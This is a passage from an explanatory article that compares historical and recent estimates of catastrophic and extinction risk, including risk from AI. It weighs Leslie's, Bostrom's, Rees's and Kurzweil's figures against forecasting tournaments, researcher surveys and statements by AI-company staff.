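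| Leslie's risk over five centuries | Constant rate per century | Same rate from 2022 to 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| 5%, before the doomsday argument | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| 30%, in the book | 6.9% | 5.4% |
| 40%, after the doomsday argument | 9.7% | 7.7% |

On these assumptions, Leslie's 5 percent is roughly equivalent to the superforecasters' 1 percent, and his 30 percent to the specialists' 6 percent. But Leslie did not believe in a constant rate, so these similar figures are not evidence of a remarkable agreement across 26 years.

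His reasoning instead implies that the risk rises as new technologies arrive and falls once people have spread beyond Earth. The doomsday argument doesn't help to establish when the danger would come, because it assigns no particular risk to any century.

Leslie's 30 percent risk could be distributed across the five centuries in many ways. If the risk in the first century were 25 percent, the combined risk in the other four would have to be only about 7 percent, compared with about 29 percent if the first-century risk were 2 percent. His figure is therefore compatible with a first-century risk well below the specialists' estimate or several times higher, and he never said which he had in mind.

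Even if Leslie had given a figure for this century, it would have covered nuclear war, disease and the rest of his list as well as AI. Comparing his converted 5.4 percent with the specialists' 3 percent for AI would make him seem nearly twice as worried about AI as they were, although he may have been much less worried. Giving AI the same share of his total as it had in the tournament would not reliably correct for this. AI accounted for half of the specialists' median there and a bit over a third of the superforecasters', but these forecasters had seen another quarter of a century of progress in AI. The shares are also not stable. In 2026 the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel attributed about 30 percent of the risk of a global catastrophe this century to AI if progress was slow, and about two-thirds if it was rapid.

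### The other early figures

Bostrom's 25 percent looks similar to the 18 percent from his poll with Müller, and both concern existential catastrophe. Bostrom included every danger, which should make his figure higher than the poll's, but the poll assumed that someone had already built the machine, which should have the opposite effect. These differences may partly cancel out, but nobody knows by how much.

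Rees gave even odds of a setback to civilisation, so the best comparison is with later estimates of disasters that kill more than a tenth of humanity. In the tournament, the median specialist put the risk of such a disaster from any cause by 2100 at 20 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 9 percent. In 2026 the median expert gave 15 percent, assuming rapid progress in AI. Rees was probably more pessimistic than most of them, but the difference may be smaller than it looks, because a nuclear war could ruin civilisation for decades without killing a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people.

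Kurzweil's "better than even chance" is consistent with every median in these surveys, but not with every individual answer. The answers to Michie's survey, in which about half of respondents called the risk of takeover "negligible", can't be placed on the same scale.

### Asking the people who build AI

Leslie and Rees had never built an AI system, and the people who had, such as Moravec, did not estimate the risk of extinction. In the later surveys, thousands of AI researchers were asked for an estimate directly. These researchers know the technology well, but Grace and colleagues caution that they are not experts in forecasting and may know little about the political and economic factors that also affect the outcome.

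Surveyed researchers still take Good's argument about an intelligence explosion seriously, but they are less confident in it than he was. In 2022 and 2023, Grace's team asked how likely it was that AI doing nearly all research would make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. The median answer in both years was "even chance".

Larger samples have not brought researchers' opinions closer together. Grace's team received 1,321 answers, enough to estimate the respondents' average view quite precisely, but that average is still based on guesses. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists public estimates from prominent people in the field that range from below 0.01 percent (Yann LeCun) to 99.9 percent (Roman Yampolskiy).

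People at the leading AI companies now give figures too, and these are as hard to compare as the early ones. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has put the chance that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10 to 25 percent. That outcome is closer to Rees's than to Leslie's, because it doesn't require human extinction.

*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several more estimates. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within the next decade above 10 percent. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put it at about 50 percent, with no time horizon in the statement cited. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 percent within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. The short period and that assumption make his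 figure hard to compare directly with Leslie's 30 percent.
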